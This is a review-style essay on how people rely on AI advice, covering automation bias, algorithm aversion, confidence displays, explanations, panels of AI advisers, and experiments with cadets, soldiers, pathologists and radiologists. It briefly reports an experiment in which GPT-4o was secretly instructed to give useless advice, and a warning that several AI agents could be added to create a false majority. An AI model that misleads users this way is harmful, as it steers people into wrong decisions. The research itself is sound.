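Every comparison between an AI and a human depends on which human the researchers chose. In the weight-guessing experiment by Logg and colleagues, where people clearly favored the algorithm's advice, the human source was the average guess of earlier participants. Landes's team used a philosopher with a doctorate, and Antoniou used professional economists. People may see an AI as an expert compared with a crowd of strangers but not compared with a professor. *Knowing About Knowing* cites earlier research in which descriptions of the human and the algorithm changed how competent each seemed, and so whether people showed algorithm aversion or appreciation. Antoniou cites a study that found a stronger implicit bias against AI when the alternative was a human expert than when it was someone like the participant.

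Several studies that Antoniou reviews find that people trust algorithms less for tasks that seem to call for intuition, such as recommending jokes. Tsuchiya and Baba's survey answers partly fit this pattern. Participants with one AI adviser rated whether it was more intelligent than they were at each task, on a scale from 0 to 6. The average was 3.5 for predicting income and 2.7 for predicting whether speed-daters wanted to meet again. Participants also switched to the AI's advice more often in the income task.

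But beliefs about the task don't fully explain how people use advice. In Tsuchiya and Baba's third task, predicting whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, people rated the AI's intelligence almost as highly as in the income task (3.4) but switched in only 33 per cent of disagreements, compared with 54 per cent in the income task. Some wrote that they couldn't let an AI take responsibility for such a decision. Logg's team found algorithm appreciation even when 286 people forecast romantic attraction, which seems a poor subject for an algorithm. According to *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020), which summarises a talk on the work, other researchers had expected the opposite.

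People's opinion of their own ability also matters. In a pension experiment reported in *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 27 per cent of participants believed their own portfolio had both a higher expected return and lower risk than the AI's. Only 3 per cent were right. Those who mistakenly held this belief closed less of the gap between their own portfolio and the AI's. However, the researchers asked about this after the decision, so some participants may have overstated the merits of their own portfolio to justify keeping it.

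How an aid is labelled matters less once people have seen it work. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people abandoned a model after watching it err, even when it outperformed the human. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) suggests that they may have expected the model to be nearly perfect and doubted that an algorithm could learn from its mistakes. People don't expect near-perfection from a human adviser, so a human's mistakes don't disappoint them in the same way.

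People can also come to favour the algorithm with experience. In *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors* (2021), people at first adopted advice from a human and from an unexplained algorithm at almost the same rate, 56 and 57.7 per cent. By day seven, the rate was 16.3 percentage points higher for the algorithm, a difference that a study of first decisions alone would have missed.

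The second study by Landes and colleagues is an exception. They gave 490 people an "AdviceAI" that was secretly GPT-4o, instructed to be either useful or useless. The useless version told one participant with lazy teammates to try daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant. After two exchanges, people rated its advice 71 points lower than the useful version's on a 100-point scale. Both versions then gave the same sensible-looking advice about a dilemma that participants had already answered.

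The poor record didn't make this advice less persuasive. Selfish and altruistic advice pushed people's answers about 24 points apart after the useful version and 29 points apart after the useless one. The data rule out a loss of influence larger than about five points. Participants seem to have judged each piece of advice on its own. That is possible when the advice is a paragraph of argument, but much harder when it is the single word "hostile" under a blurred aircraft, because a person may have only the adviser's record to judge it by.

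### Claims about testing and accuracy

In an earlier face-matching experiment, Kokje and colleagues (2024) told participants different accuracy rates for an AI whose real accuracy never changed. Participants followed its predictions more when the stated rate was high and less when it was low, so the description alone changed how much they relied on the AI.

As with the "well-tested" aid in the aircraft task, people who read the high figure reasoned correctly from misleading information, so the fault lies with whoever supplied it. Outside the laboratory, that would be a vendor who quotes the accuracy from a favourable test, or a manager who repeats it. Giving users a realistic figure would solve the problem more directly than training them to be more sceptical.

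In the aircraft task, telling people that an aid had gone through "extensive testing" raised switching by less than two percentage points. People given that description have to guess how accurate a tested aid is and how much worse an unfinished one would be. The two experiments differ in too many ways to prove that numbers work better than adjectives, but researchers could easily test this by giving both kinds of description to people doing the same task.

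People can also learn how accurate an aid is without being told. Kokje and colleagues cite a 2023 face-matching study in which participants adjusted their reliance to the algorithm's real accuracy, though nobody had told them what it was. In another study, participants who were told after each pair whether they had been right relied more on the AI after it had repeatedly given them correct advice. A false claim about an aid's accuracy may therefore lose influence over time if people get feedback, but few of the experiments described here, and few of the jobs they imitate, provide it.

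### Stated confidence

A confidence rating can be more useful than an overall accuracy rate because it applies to a single recommendation. For example, a person who is right 75 per cent of the time alone might use one of two aids, each of which is right 80 per cent of the time. If the first aid shows "80 per cent" on every case, the person does best by always following it, and will be right 80 per cent of the time. If the second accurately shows "95 per cent" on half the cases and "65 per cent" on the other half, the person can follow it when it shows 95 per cent and use their own judgement otherwise, and will be right in 85 per cent of cases on average.

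Metacognitive sensitivity is how well confidence ratings distinguish right answers from wrong ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) confirmed in a behavioural experiment that people make better decisions when an AI's metacognitive sensitivity is higher. However, Lee, Pruitt and colleagues (2025), in *Metacognitive sensitivity*, cite research in which high AI confidence raised people's trust even when the AI was inaccurate.

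Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026), tested what happens when an AI's confidence rating is wrong. They had 184 people solve 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. After answering once, participants saw a suggestion from a simulated AI that was "highly", "moderately" or "slightly" confident, and could answer again. The AI was right on ten puzzles. Its confidence was high when it was right and low when it was wrong on eight puzzles, the reverse on seven, and moderate on the other five.

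Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the puzzles where the AI's confidence matched the truth and by only 2 points where it didn't. The researchers also calculated an index of automation bias, where 1 means that people whose first answer was right were as likely to accept wrong advice as to reject it. The index was 0.46 when the AI was wrong with high confidence and 0.14 when it was wrong with low confidence. A similar index for rejecting correct advice was about 0.5 with high confidence and about 6 with low confidence. So people treated the rating as informative, although a high or low rating matched the truth in only eight of fifteen cases, barely better than chance.

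The size of these effects is uncertain because each puzzle came with the same advice and the same confidence rating for every participant. The puzzles shown with high confidence may have been ones on which people are easily persuaded to give up a correct answer, whatever the rating. If the rating alone drove behaviour, the automation bias index for moderate confidence should lie between the other two, but it was the lowest of the three, at 0.07, which suggests that the puzzles also had an effect. Showing each puzzle with high confidence to half the participants and with low confidence to the rest would have separated the effect of the rating from that of the puzzle.

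Displayed scores have shown less encouraging results in image tasks. Kokje and colleagues discuss three face-matching studies in which people saw a similarity score for the two photographs. Two found no difference in overall performance between the score and a plain "match" or "mismatch". The third found a marginal improvement, but only when the advice was correct. The score did not reduce reliance on wrong advice in any of the three, and in the team's own 2026 experiments it was no more helpful overall than the plain verdict. One reason may be that a similarity of 60 per cent is not a 60 per cent chance that the faces belong to the same person. The team's software derives the score from a measure of distance between two images, and users have no obvious way to turn it into a probability.

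### Success or failure

Sánchez Olszewski (2024), in *Designing Human-AI Systems*, tested a change in framing that adds no information. Online participants acted as recruiters and decided which of 15 business-school students to invite to an interview. They saw each student's grades, work experience and test score, along with a statistical model's prediction. Some participants saw the probability of success, others saw the probability of failure, and the rest saw both in a small table. The analysis covers 749 of the 750 people recruited.

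The wording had no significant effect on how often people agreed with the AI. It also had no significant effect among the 360 participants who passed both attention checks, but this smaller comparison is less reliable. Only 42 per cent of those who read about success passed both checks, compared with 55 per cent of those who read about failure, so the remaining groups may have differed in more than the wording they read.

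Participants did not answer before seeing the AI's advice, so the result shows whether they agreed with it, not whether they changed their answers. A student with an 80 per cent chance of success probably also has good grades, and most people would invite that student however the advice was worded. The wording might have changed how keen they were without changing their decision, and a measure of agreement would miss that.

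In many classic framing studies, participants had little information beyond a percentage. In one, they rated basketball players knowing only the share of shots each had made or missed. Sánchez Olszewski suggests that the students' grades and experience drew attention away from the wording. If so, framing could matter more when software shows only a score without the underlying case. The paper also cites a 2012 study of an automated fraud report in which the framing changed Mexican participants' intention to investigate but not Americans'. This is a single comparison of stated intentions, but it suggests that a null result in one country may not hold in another.

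In the same experiment, some participants saw the AI with a human name and face. They agreed with it about four percentage points less often than those who saw a plain "AI". The difference appeared only among people who passed both checks, and it was not statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

### Added reasons

A rationale may help people judge advice, since a bad argument is a sign of bad advice. But people seem to use it mainly to check for obvious nonsense.

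In the pension experiment, 400 South Korean employees divided an imaginary retirement balance among 11 investment products, with a cash bonus that depended on simulated returns. An AI then recommended either an aggressive portfolio or a conservative one, with or without a short paragraph of reasons, and participants could revise their choice. GPT-4 Turbo produced the aggressive portfolio and GPT-4o the conservative one, but participants did not know which model was advising them. The experiment therefore compares two pieces of advice and does not measure how people react to a model's name.

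The AI's recommendations clearly affected people's final portfolios, which differed between the two groups by 37 per cent of the distance between the two recommendations. Neither which recommendation people received nor whether it came with reasons significantly changed how close they moved to it. The 37 per cent figure was 32 without reasons and 41 with them, a difference that chance could easily produce. But the margin of error is about 13 points, so reasons could still have a moderate effect that 400 people were too few to detect. Choi and colleagues also can't say whether anyone relied on the AI too much, because the right portfolio depends on how much risk a person wants.

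In the third study by Landes and colleagues, all 663 participants got selfish advice with plausible reasons, absurd reasons, or no reasons (only filler that restated the dilemma). In the laptop dilemma, for example, the absurd reason was that laptops are known to become sentient and might feel underappreciated at 200 dollars. Advice without reasons moved people about 7 points towards the selfish option. Advice with plausible reasons moved them roughly 10 points, which was not significantly more, and advice with absurd reasons moved them 7 points the other way.

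Participants rated the AI highest for trustworthiness and quality when it gave good reasons, but they followed it no more than when it only told them what to do. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to advice that "seems good enough". They had not predicted that absurd reasons would backfire, so that result needs to be replicated. Those reasons also involved sentient laptops and fortune-telling squirrels, whereas an AI that makes a real mistake usually gives reasons that sound plausible.

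Explanations can also lower trust without helping people choose. Irlenbusch describes an experiment on classifying film reviews in which highlighted keywords or confidence scores reduced trust in the system when its logic looked strange to people. Logic that looks strange can still be right, so a reader who distrusts it may reject good advice.

### More than one adviser

Tsuchiya and Baba gave their 348 participants one, three or five AI advisers, each right in 70 per cent of cases. Having several advisers instead of one had no significant effect on how often people switched to the majority's answer. With about 30 people in each group, only a large difference would have shown up. Giving three AIs human names, faces and a chatty tone also did not change how much people relied on them.

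How far the advisers agreed made a much bigger difference, and it should have. If each adviser is right 70 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the odds that the majority is right are

(0.7 / 0.3)^m,

where m is the number of votes for the majority minus the number against. A split of two to one gives m = 1 and odds of 2.3 to 1, or 70 per cent, no better than a single adviser. Three votes to none gives odds of 12.7 to 1, or 93 per cent. The table sets these figures beside the share of disagreements in which participants switched to the majority's answer.

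| Votes | Chance that the majority is right | Switching: income | Switching: reoffending | Switching: dating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One adviser | 70% | 54% | 33% | 43% |
| 2 to 1 | 70% | 44% | 28% | 35% |
| 3 to 0 | 93% | 84% | 56% | 63% |
| 3 to 2 | 70% | 30% | 21% | 28% |
| 4 to 1 | 93% | 74% | 38% | 42% |
| 5 to 0 | 99% | 88% | 67% | 65% |

People switched far more often when the advisers were unanimous. They also seem to have given a lone dissenter more weight than the arithmetic justifies, since in all three tasks they switched less often when the advisers split four to one than when all three advisers on a smaller panel agreed. However, different people saw the panels of three and five, and the advisers' errors were not really independent. The advisers were all decision trees (simple chains of yes-or-no rules) trained on the same 500 cases, so they tended to agree on easy cases and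 split on hard ones. On a hard case, a majority is therefore less reliable than the table suggests.

People were more likely to follow advice when the advisers were unanimous, whether the advice was right or wrong. With three advisers in the income task, switching to a correct majority rose from 46 per cent when the panel was split to 90 per cent when it was unanimous. Switching to a wrong majority, which counts as over-reliance, rose from 40 to 79 per cent. But participants could not tell which unanimous verdicts were wrong, and following all of them would usually have been the better policy.

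That policy is less reliable when the advisers aren't independent, and users can rarely check whether they are. Five copies of one model will agree almost every time, so their agreement is little more evidence than one copy's answer. Tsuchiya and Baba warn that someone could exploit this by adding agents to create an artificial majority, which is much easier than recruiting five human experts to give the same wrong advice.

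## Do trained people follow wrong advice less often?

People who use decision aids at work usually know their task better than members of the public know military aircraft. That skill can help them recognize a wrong recommendation on their own, and AI training may teach them how such systems fail. Experiments with cadets, soldiers and doctors have begun to show how trained people respond to wrong advice, but they rarely separate the effect of task skill from that of knowledge about AI.

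### West Point cadets

Kahn and colleagues surveyed their cadets in May 2025. All were taking the academy's compulsory introductory course in international relations, so they came from every field of study. The course director emailed 529 cadets and offered a bonus worth 0.1 per cent of the course marks, and 236 completed the survey. The researchers compared them with the 702 people in the 2022 nine-country sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

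The researchers thought cadets might follow wrong advice either more or less often than the public. Officers under pressure to decide quickly might hand decisions to a machine, and most know little about how AI works. But West Point teaches AI to all its cadets, who can expect to use such systems in combat. Either way, the researchers predicted that cadets would reject correct advice less often than the public.

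In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against the guide, cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. By the researchers' count, the two groups rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44.4 and 45.1 per cent of trials. Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets are less prone to automation bias than the public but no less prone to algorithm aversion.

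### What the percentages count

Each of the four percentages is a share of all trials, including those in which the error it measures was impossible. The table shows them recalculated, assuming that half of each group's trials had wrong advice.

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 1,592 | 516 |
| Switched to wrong advice | 143 | 20 |
| As a share of all trials | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| As a share of trials with wrong advice | about 18% | about 8% |
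| Counted as rejecting correct advice | 718 | 229 |
| As a share of all trials | 45.1% | 44.4% |
| As a share of trials with correct advice | about 90% | about 89% |

The rates for wrong advice must be close to correct. Even if every trial outside these counts had wrong advice, the rates would be 16.4 per cent for the public and 7.0 per cent for cadets. They also match the researchers' regression, which predicts 18.2 per cent for the public (95 per cent confidence interval 15.0 to 21.3) and 8.3 per cent for cadets (4.4 to 12.1).

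The 90 per cent figure is harder to believe, because it would mean that the public accepted 18 per cent of wrong advice but only 10 per cent of correct advice. More likely, the trials include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant from the start. The size of the public's total already suggested this, and the cadets' total of 516 is also consistent with it, since the design should have given them about 524 easy rounds with AI advice in all.

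This would distort the cadets' figures more than the public's, because cadets were right more often. In the practice rounds they correctly identified 77 per cent of the aircraft, against 52 per cent for the comparison group. If their first answers in the easy rounds were as accurate as in practice, the AI's correct advice would have matched the cadets' answers in about 199 of 258 trials and differed from them in the other 59. The same reasoning gives rough estimates of the over-reliance and under-reliance rates for both groups.

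| Estimates | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice contradicts a right first answer | 414 trials | 199 trials |
| Over-reliance rate | 35% | 10% |
| Correct advice contradicts a wrong first answer | 382 trials | 59 trials |
| Under-reliance rate | 80% | 51% |

On these estimates, cadets made both errors less often than the public, but their under-reliance rate is very uncertain. If ten more or ten fewer of their trials had correct advice, it would be 37 or 67 per cent. If the time limit cut their accuracy to 67 per cent, it would be about 66 per cent. The public's figures look odd because they imply that people accepted 35 per cent of wrong advice but only 20 per cent of correct advice. The public may have done better in the easy rounds than in practice. If 65 per cent of their first answers were right, they would have accepted about 28 per cent of both wrong and correct advice.

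The gap in over-reliance appears in every version of the calculation and is probably larger than published. The data do not support the finding that cadets were just as averse to correct advice, because the count behind it combines cadets who rejected the advice with cadets who already had the right answer. The same problem weakens Kahn and colleagues' finding that both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they followed wrong advice.

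### How cadets used the description of the aid

The study gives two sets of switching rates. In its summary tables, cadets switched in 14 per cent of rounds and the public in 23 per cent, counting every round with advice, easy or hard, from the AI or the analyst. The text gives rates about half as high, 6.5 and 11.6 per cent, without stating which rounds they cover. The trial counts above don't resolve the difference. If half of the advice was wrong, cadets switched in about 9.5 per cent of the easy rounds with AI advice and the public in about 14 per cent, which is between the two sets. In all three sets of figures, cadets switched at most about 70 per cent as often as the public.

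Only the text breaks the rates down by how the aid was described. Cadets switched in 8.5 per cent of rounds when they read that the aid had been through extensive testing and training, and in 4.6 per cent when they read that it was still undergoing both. The rates for the young members of the public were 11.7 and 11.4 per cent. Whatever these rates count, only the cadets responded to the claim about testing. Neither group distinguished much between the AI and the human analyst.

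Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of "justified confidence", meaning that a person's expectations of a system match its real accuracy. But half of the advice was wrong under either description, so the result shows only that cadets read the description and used it.

Cadets trusted AI about as much as the comparison group overall, with an average score of 0.61 against 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1. They were more likely to find AI exciting and to see beneficial uses for it, but they doubted its accuracy. Among the public, people who thought AI more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 26.6 percentage points, while among cadets those who disagreed outnumbered those who agreed by 6.9 points. The overall trust score doesn't reflect this difference, but someone who doesn't expect AI to be more accurate than a human has a reason to keep their own answer.

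### Does training explain the gap?

The study compared cadets with other people, who differ from them in much more than their lessons on AI. The researchers didn't train anyone, and Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove training made the difference. The study was nevertheless covered under the headline *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (Defense One, 2026). Horowitz told Defense One that the result suggests such training "could be effective", and that the cadets' training is probably not representative of the military as a whole.

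The cadets were better at recognising aircraft, so the most obvious alternative explanation is that they needed advice less. To account for this, the researchers ran a regression on the trials with wrong advice, controlling for practice score, age, sex, attitudes to AI and background in AI. After these adjustments, the odds that a cadet followed wrong advice were still 0.39 times those of a member of the public. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.19 to 0.81, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

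Skill could still explain the difference between cadets and the public, because five practice images measure it badly. If the images were equally hard, luck accounts for about two thirds of the variation in cadets' scores and more among the public. Adjusting for the score therefore removes only part of the real difference in skill, and the rest appears in the regression as an effect of West Point. Skill should also have two opposite effects in these trials. Skilled participants start with the right answer more often, so wrong advice has more chances to mislead them, but they are also more likely to notice that it is wrong. These opposite effects may be why the practice score didn't predict who followed wrong advice.

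Another problem is that chatbots came into wide use during the three years between the surveys. Kahn and colleagues reply that the aircraft task doesn't depend on technical knowledge, that ordinary people's understanding of AI has probably changed little (especially outside the United States), and that the important difference between the groups is the cadets' training. The first point is sound for identifying aircraft, but it doesn't cover the advice, since people who have spent two years catching chatbots in mistakes may treat an algorithm differently. The researchers acknowledge that some of the cadets' greater background in AI is "undoubtedly" due to the spread of AI tools since 2022. Because every cadet answered in 2025 and nobody else did, no statistical adjustment can separate the effect of the year from that of the academy.

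The groups were also less alike than the phrase "demographically similar" implies. The cadets were studying in the United States, while the comparison group came from nine countries, and the regression doesn't adjust for country. More of the cadets were men (72 per cent, against 43 per cent of the comparison group), and more had a scientific or technical education (59 per cent, against 36 per cent). West Point also selects its students, and they choose a military career, so they may take a target identification task more seriously than people who answer surveys for pay.

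One result is evidence against the idea that knowledge of AI protected the cadets. They scored far higher than the public on the index of background in AI, 0.41 against 0.25, and 14 per cent answered both quiz questions correctly. But in the regression, background in AI didn't predict who followed wrong advice. If lessons on AI work by teaching people about AI, those who know more should make fewer of these errors. The estimate is too imprecise to exclude a modest effect, and the lessons might have taught habits that a quiz doesn't capture. The study does support the conclusion that people at West Point in 2025 followed wrong advice less often than the public, but the reasons may have little to do with AI.

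A better test would use only cadets. The academy could randomly split a class in half, teach one half the AI course in one term and the other half the same course in a later term, and give everyone the aircraft task between the two. Both halves would have been selected the same way, had the same military training and be in the same year, so any gap between them would come from the course.

### Soldiers deciding on strikes

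An Israeli study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), gave serving military personnel a more realistic system, a close replica of AI software that the military uses to recommend targets. Its two experiments had 2,015 participants, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software. The gap was widest when the strike would cause high collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

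The researchers call this algorithm aversion and report no evidence of automation bias. But comparing approval rates between sources can't rule out automation bias. In an invented example, soldiers approve 70 per cent of the strikes that officers recommend and 60 per cent of those that software recommends. If only half of the software's targets are valid, the soldiers prefer the officers' recommendations but still approve too many of the software's. To test for automation bias, researchers would have to know which recommendations were wrong and count how many of those the soldiers approved.

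The experiment also had no civilian group, so it can't show what military training contributed. Its results suggest that the cadets' indifference between an algorithm and an analyst may not extend to decisions that could kill civilians. Shereshevsky describes the experiment as a single study with clear limitations, and uses it mainly to argue that legal scholars have assumed automation bias in targeting without testing for it.

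### Pathologists estimating tumour cells

Doctors who read medical images have years of practice at the task, unlike cadets identifying aircraft. For *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) recruited 28 people who work in pathology, of whom 25 were pathologists and 15 had more than 15 years' experience. The participants estimated the percentage of cells that were tumour cells in 20 images of stained tissue. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test on a sample with too few tumour cells can miss a mutation. Two weeks later, the participants judged the same images again with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each session, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown.

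The AI was a working cell detector, and the researchers did not invent its mistakes. It was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. The researchers counted an estimate of the percentage of tumour cells as correct if it fell on the same side of 25 per cent as the true figure, because one kind of DNA sequencing requires 25 per cent tumour cells.

Of the 560 estimates experts made with the AI, 67 had crossed the 25 per cent line to the AI's side. The change corrected the expert's mistake in 29 cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in the other 38. Rosbach and colleagues divide 38 by 560 and report an automation bias rate of 7 per cent.

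That figure is a share of all estimates. It is between the cadets' 3.9 per cent and the public's 9.0 per cent, but the three rates can't be meaningfully compared because the aids made errors at different rates and the tasks differed. The researchers note that it falls within the range of 6 to 11 per cent found across medical specialties in a 2012 review, but the aids in those studies may also have differed in accuracy.

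Some of the 38 changes may have had nothing to do with the AI. Estimates of cell percentages by eye are known to vary, and a pathologist who says 23 per cent one day could easily say 27 per cent two weeks later. A group that judged the images twice without AI would have shown how often that happens. Some of the 29 helpful changes may also have been unrelated to the AI.

With the AI, the experts' mean error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when there was no countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 when there was one. But among the changes that crossed the 25 per cent line towards the AI, harmful ones outnumbered helpful ones by nine, a difference small enough to be chance. Both results are possible because estimates can move closer to the truth on most images and still end up on the wrong side of the line on a few.

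#### Time pressure and experience

Automation bias was equally frequent with and without the countdown, with 19 cases in 280 estimates each. Rosbach and colleagues argue that time pressure made the cases more severe, because the average error in them was 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without. With only 19 cases on each side and errors that varied widely, that difference could well be chance.

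There is better evidence that time pressure increased reliance in general. On a version of the weight of advice that always lies between 0 and 1, the experts averaged 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference. But this increase is across good and bad estimates combined, and the AI helped on average, so relying on it more with only ten seconds to look may have been the right response.

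More experienced participants relied on the AI less. The researchers grouped people into four bands of experience, from under five years to over 15, and reliance fell by about 0.06 with each step up. That would put the most experienced about 0.18 below the least experienced, although only two participants were in the lowest band. Participants who were more confident in their unaided estimates also relied slightly less on the AI, while those who were more confident in their final estimates had relied on it more. The last result needn't mean that confidence leads to reliance, because people have good reason to feel surer of a final answer when they see that it is close to the computer's.

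These results don't show that experience protects against wrong advice. The measure covers all advice, and an expert who moves less towards the AI's errors may also move less towards its correct answers. Rosbach and colleagues make this point too. They didn't report separately how often experienced and inexperienced participants accepted wrong advice, and 38 cases would have left little to compare.

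The experts as a group gave more weight to good advice than to bad. In a model of their final estimates, the AI's figure had a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than the expert's own first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. Part of this difference would appear even if the experts couldn't tell good advice from bad, because a second attempt at an image tends to correct a bad first estimate, which moves it towards the AI's figure when that figure is closer to the truth. Even so, the weight of 0.30 means that bad advice still influenced their estimates.

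The researchers describe the overall weight on the AI's figure, 0.44, as anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to a number one has just seen. But excluding ties, the AI was closer to the truth than the expert in 297 of 531 cases (56 per cent), and it is sensible to give roughly equal weight to two estimates that are about equally good. The 0.44 is therefore evidence that the AI influenced the experts, but hardly that it influenced them too much.

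### Radiologists who gave the AI too little weight

A much larger experiment with doctors found the opposite problem. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. For each possible abnormality, the radiologists gave a probability that it was present and recommended whether to follow it up. They saw either an AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both, or neither. Since many chest conditions have no definitive test, the researchers used the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists as the right answer.

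The AI, which used only the X-ray, was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists. When they saw its predictions, the gap between their probability estimates and the AI's narrowed by 18 per cent, but their accuracy didn't improve on average. Seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4 per cent.

On average, gains in some cases cancelled out losses in others. Radiologists did better with the AI when it was confident that an abnormality was absent, and worse when it was uncertain. They also did better with it when they had been unsure themselves, and worse when they had been confident that the patient didn't have the condition.

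To explain this pattern, Agarwal and colleagues compare each radiologist with an ideal reasoner who combines the evidence correctly. They work with odds, the probability that a condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent. In simplified form, their model is

log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(radiologist's own odds).

The strength of the evidence is the number by which the AI's prediction should multiply the odds. For an ideal reasoner, b and d both equal 1, but in the best-fitting version of the model, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88.

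Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of an abnormality, which is odds of 0.25, and the AI's prediction is strong enough to multiply the odds by six. The correct result is odds of 1.5, or a probability of 60 per cent. With the estimated weights the calculation is

0.26 × log 6 + 0.88 × log 0.25 = −0.75,

using natural logarithms. This corresponds to odds of 0.47, or a probability of 32 per cent. The radiologist has moved in the right direction but less than a third of the way. Agarwal and colleagues call this automation neglect, and reserve "automation bias" for people who give the AI's evidence more weight than their own.

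Underweighting can't explain why the AI sometimes made radiologists worse, because a person who only reacts too weakly to good evidence should still gain something from it. The researchers trace the harm to radiologists also treating the AI's prediction as independent of their own judgement, although both are based on the same X-ray. Suppose 10 per cent of patients have a condition, a radiologist has examined a faint shadow and dismissed it, and the AI gives a probability of 30 per cent. On its own, 30 per cent is a reason to worry more, because it is higher than 10 per cent. But if the AI's prediction is based on the same shadow, the radiologist has already taken that evidence into account and should ignore the prediction. In the experiment, radiologists on average raised their estimates when the AI's prediction was between 20 and 60 per cent, where an ideal reasoner would have lowered them.

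About 60 per cent of these radiologists had worked with AI tools before. All of them received an explanation of how this system was built and how it compared with radiologists, looked through 50 example X-rays with its output, and had to pass a comprehension test. Because everyone got the same instruction, the experiment can't measure its effect, but the radiologists still didn't combine the AI's output with their own judgment correctly. A later analysis of the same data, which Agarwal and colleagues cite, found that neither years of experience nor accuracy without the AI reliably predicted who would benefit from using it.

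The researchers judged correctness by a panel's opinion, so a radiologist who disagreed with the panel may sometimes have been right. The main results held when the researchers defined correctness in other ways or used only the cases where the panel was clear. They also held whether or not radiologists could earn a bonus for accuracy.

### Why the same experts can seem to do both

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023), the best-known earlier study of radiologists, seemed to establish that experts over-rely on AI. The researchers asked 27 radiologists to rate breast X-rays on the standard scale of suspicion, and showed them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Some suggestions were deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was right, inexperienced, moderately experienced and very experienced readers all chose the correct category about 80 per cent of the time.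 When it was wrong, accuracy fell to about 20 per cent for inexperienced readers, 25 per cent for the moderately experienced and 45 per cent for the very experienced.

Because the figures measure how often readers were right rather than how often they changed their minds, they include some wrong choices that readers would have made without help. They still suggest a strong influence, which raises the question of why radiologists followed a machine so readily in 2023 but gave one too little weight in the experiment by Agarwal's team.

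Much of the contradiction comes from the yardstick. The mammography and pathology studies count the damage that wrong advice does, while Agarwal and colleagues ask whether doctors give advice the weight that its accuracy deserves over all cases. One person can fail both tests. Imagine a pathologist who estimates 20 per cent tumour cells in a sample where the truth is 22 per cent, and an AI that estimates 40. If the pathologist gives the AI a weight of only 0.3, the final estimate is

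0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 40 = 26 per cent.

That crosses the 25 per cent threshold and counts as automation bias. But if the AI is usually more accurate than the pathologist, a weight of 0.3 also means that the pathologist relies on it too little over many samples.

The aids also differed in accuracy, so a doctor who behaved the same way in all three experiments could seem too trusting in one and too skeptical in another. Agarwal's radiologists had an aid that was better than most of them, so any reluctance to follow it made them less accurate. Dratsch's team planted errors, so a reader who gave the suggestions reasonable weight was bound to lose accuracy when they were wrong. The pathologists had a detector about as good as they were.

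How often people appear to follow wrong advice also depends on the form of the answer. A radiologist who sees a probability can shift their estimate from 20 to 32 per cent without changing the recommendation. On a scale of a few categories, a small change of mind may leave the answer the same or move it to the next category, which counts as a complete error. The aircraft task allows only two answers, so it records the influence of wrong advice only when a participant switches to the wrong answer.

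Experience makes people less inclined to shift their judgments towards advice, as the pathologists showed, so they avoid some of the aid's mistakes but also miss some of its corrections. Whether this helps them overall depends on how good the aid is and whether they resist its advice when it is wrong. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis in which the radiologists who gained most from the AI were those with the most realistic beliefs about their own accuracy. Years on the job don't guarantee realistic beliefs, and neither the cadets' quiz on AI nor their practice score measured them.

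## Why do people accept wrong advice, and what makes them check it?

People can accept wrong advice for several reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing about another. Researchers most often propose four:

- Checking takes effort. If people accept errors to save effort, they should catch more when checking gets easier or pays better.
- People believe the machine knows better. They should then follow it less once they learn that it is less accurate than they thought.
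- An answer they have already seen pulls their own judgement towards it, which psychologists call anchoring. The pull should remain even when people know the answer is worthless.
- People doubt their own skill. They should then take less advice from any source as their confidence grows, even if the confidence is unjustified.

These causes can also work together. Someone who thinks an aid is nearly always right has little reason to spend a minute checking it.

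### When rejecting advice takes work

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment on 2,784 people in support of the explanations based on effort and belief. According to the report, participants corrected fewer of an AI's errors when correcting took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably. The original paper, *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), reports more mixed results.

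Participants checked figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from ten company reports. They saw statements such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI" and judged whether each was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves and planted errors like those that language models make. Half of the participants had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected one, while the others only had to mark it as incorrect. The researchers scored the answers for the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

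The extra work of having to enter the right figure made people reject fewer figures. They missed more errors, as the summary reports, but they also rejected fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68 per cent against 66, although the difference disappeared in a statistical model that adjusted for age, attitudes and other characteristics.

The experiment also changed the effort needed to reject a figure more than the effort needed to check it, since everyone had to read the same table to check it. People who have to supply the right figure when they reject one may accept it out of laziness, or because they looked for a better figure and couldn't find one.

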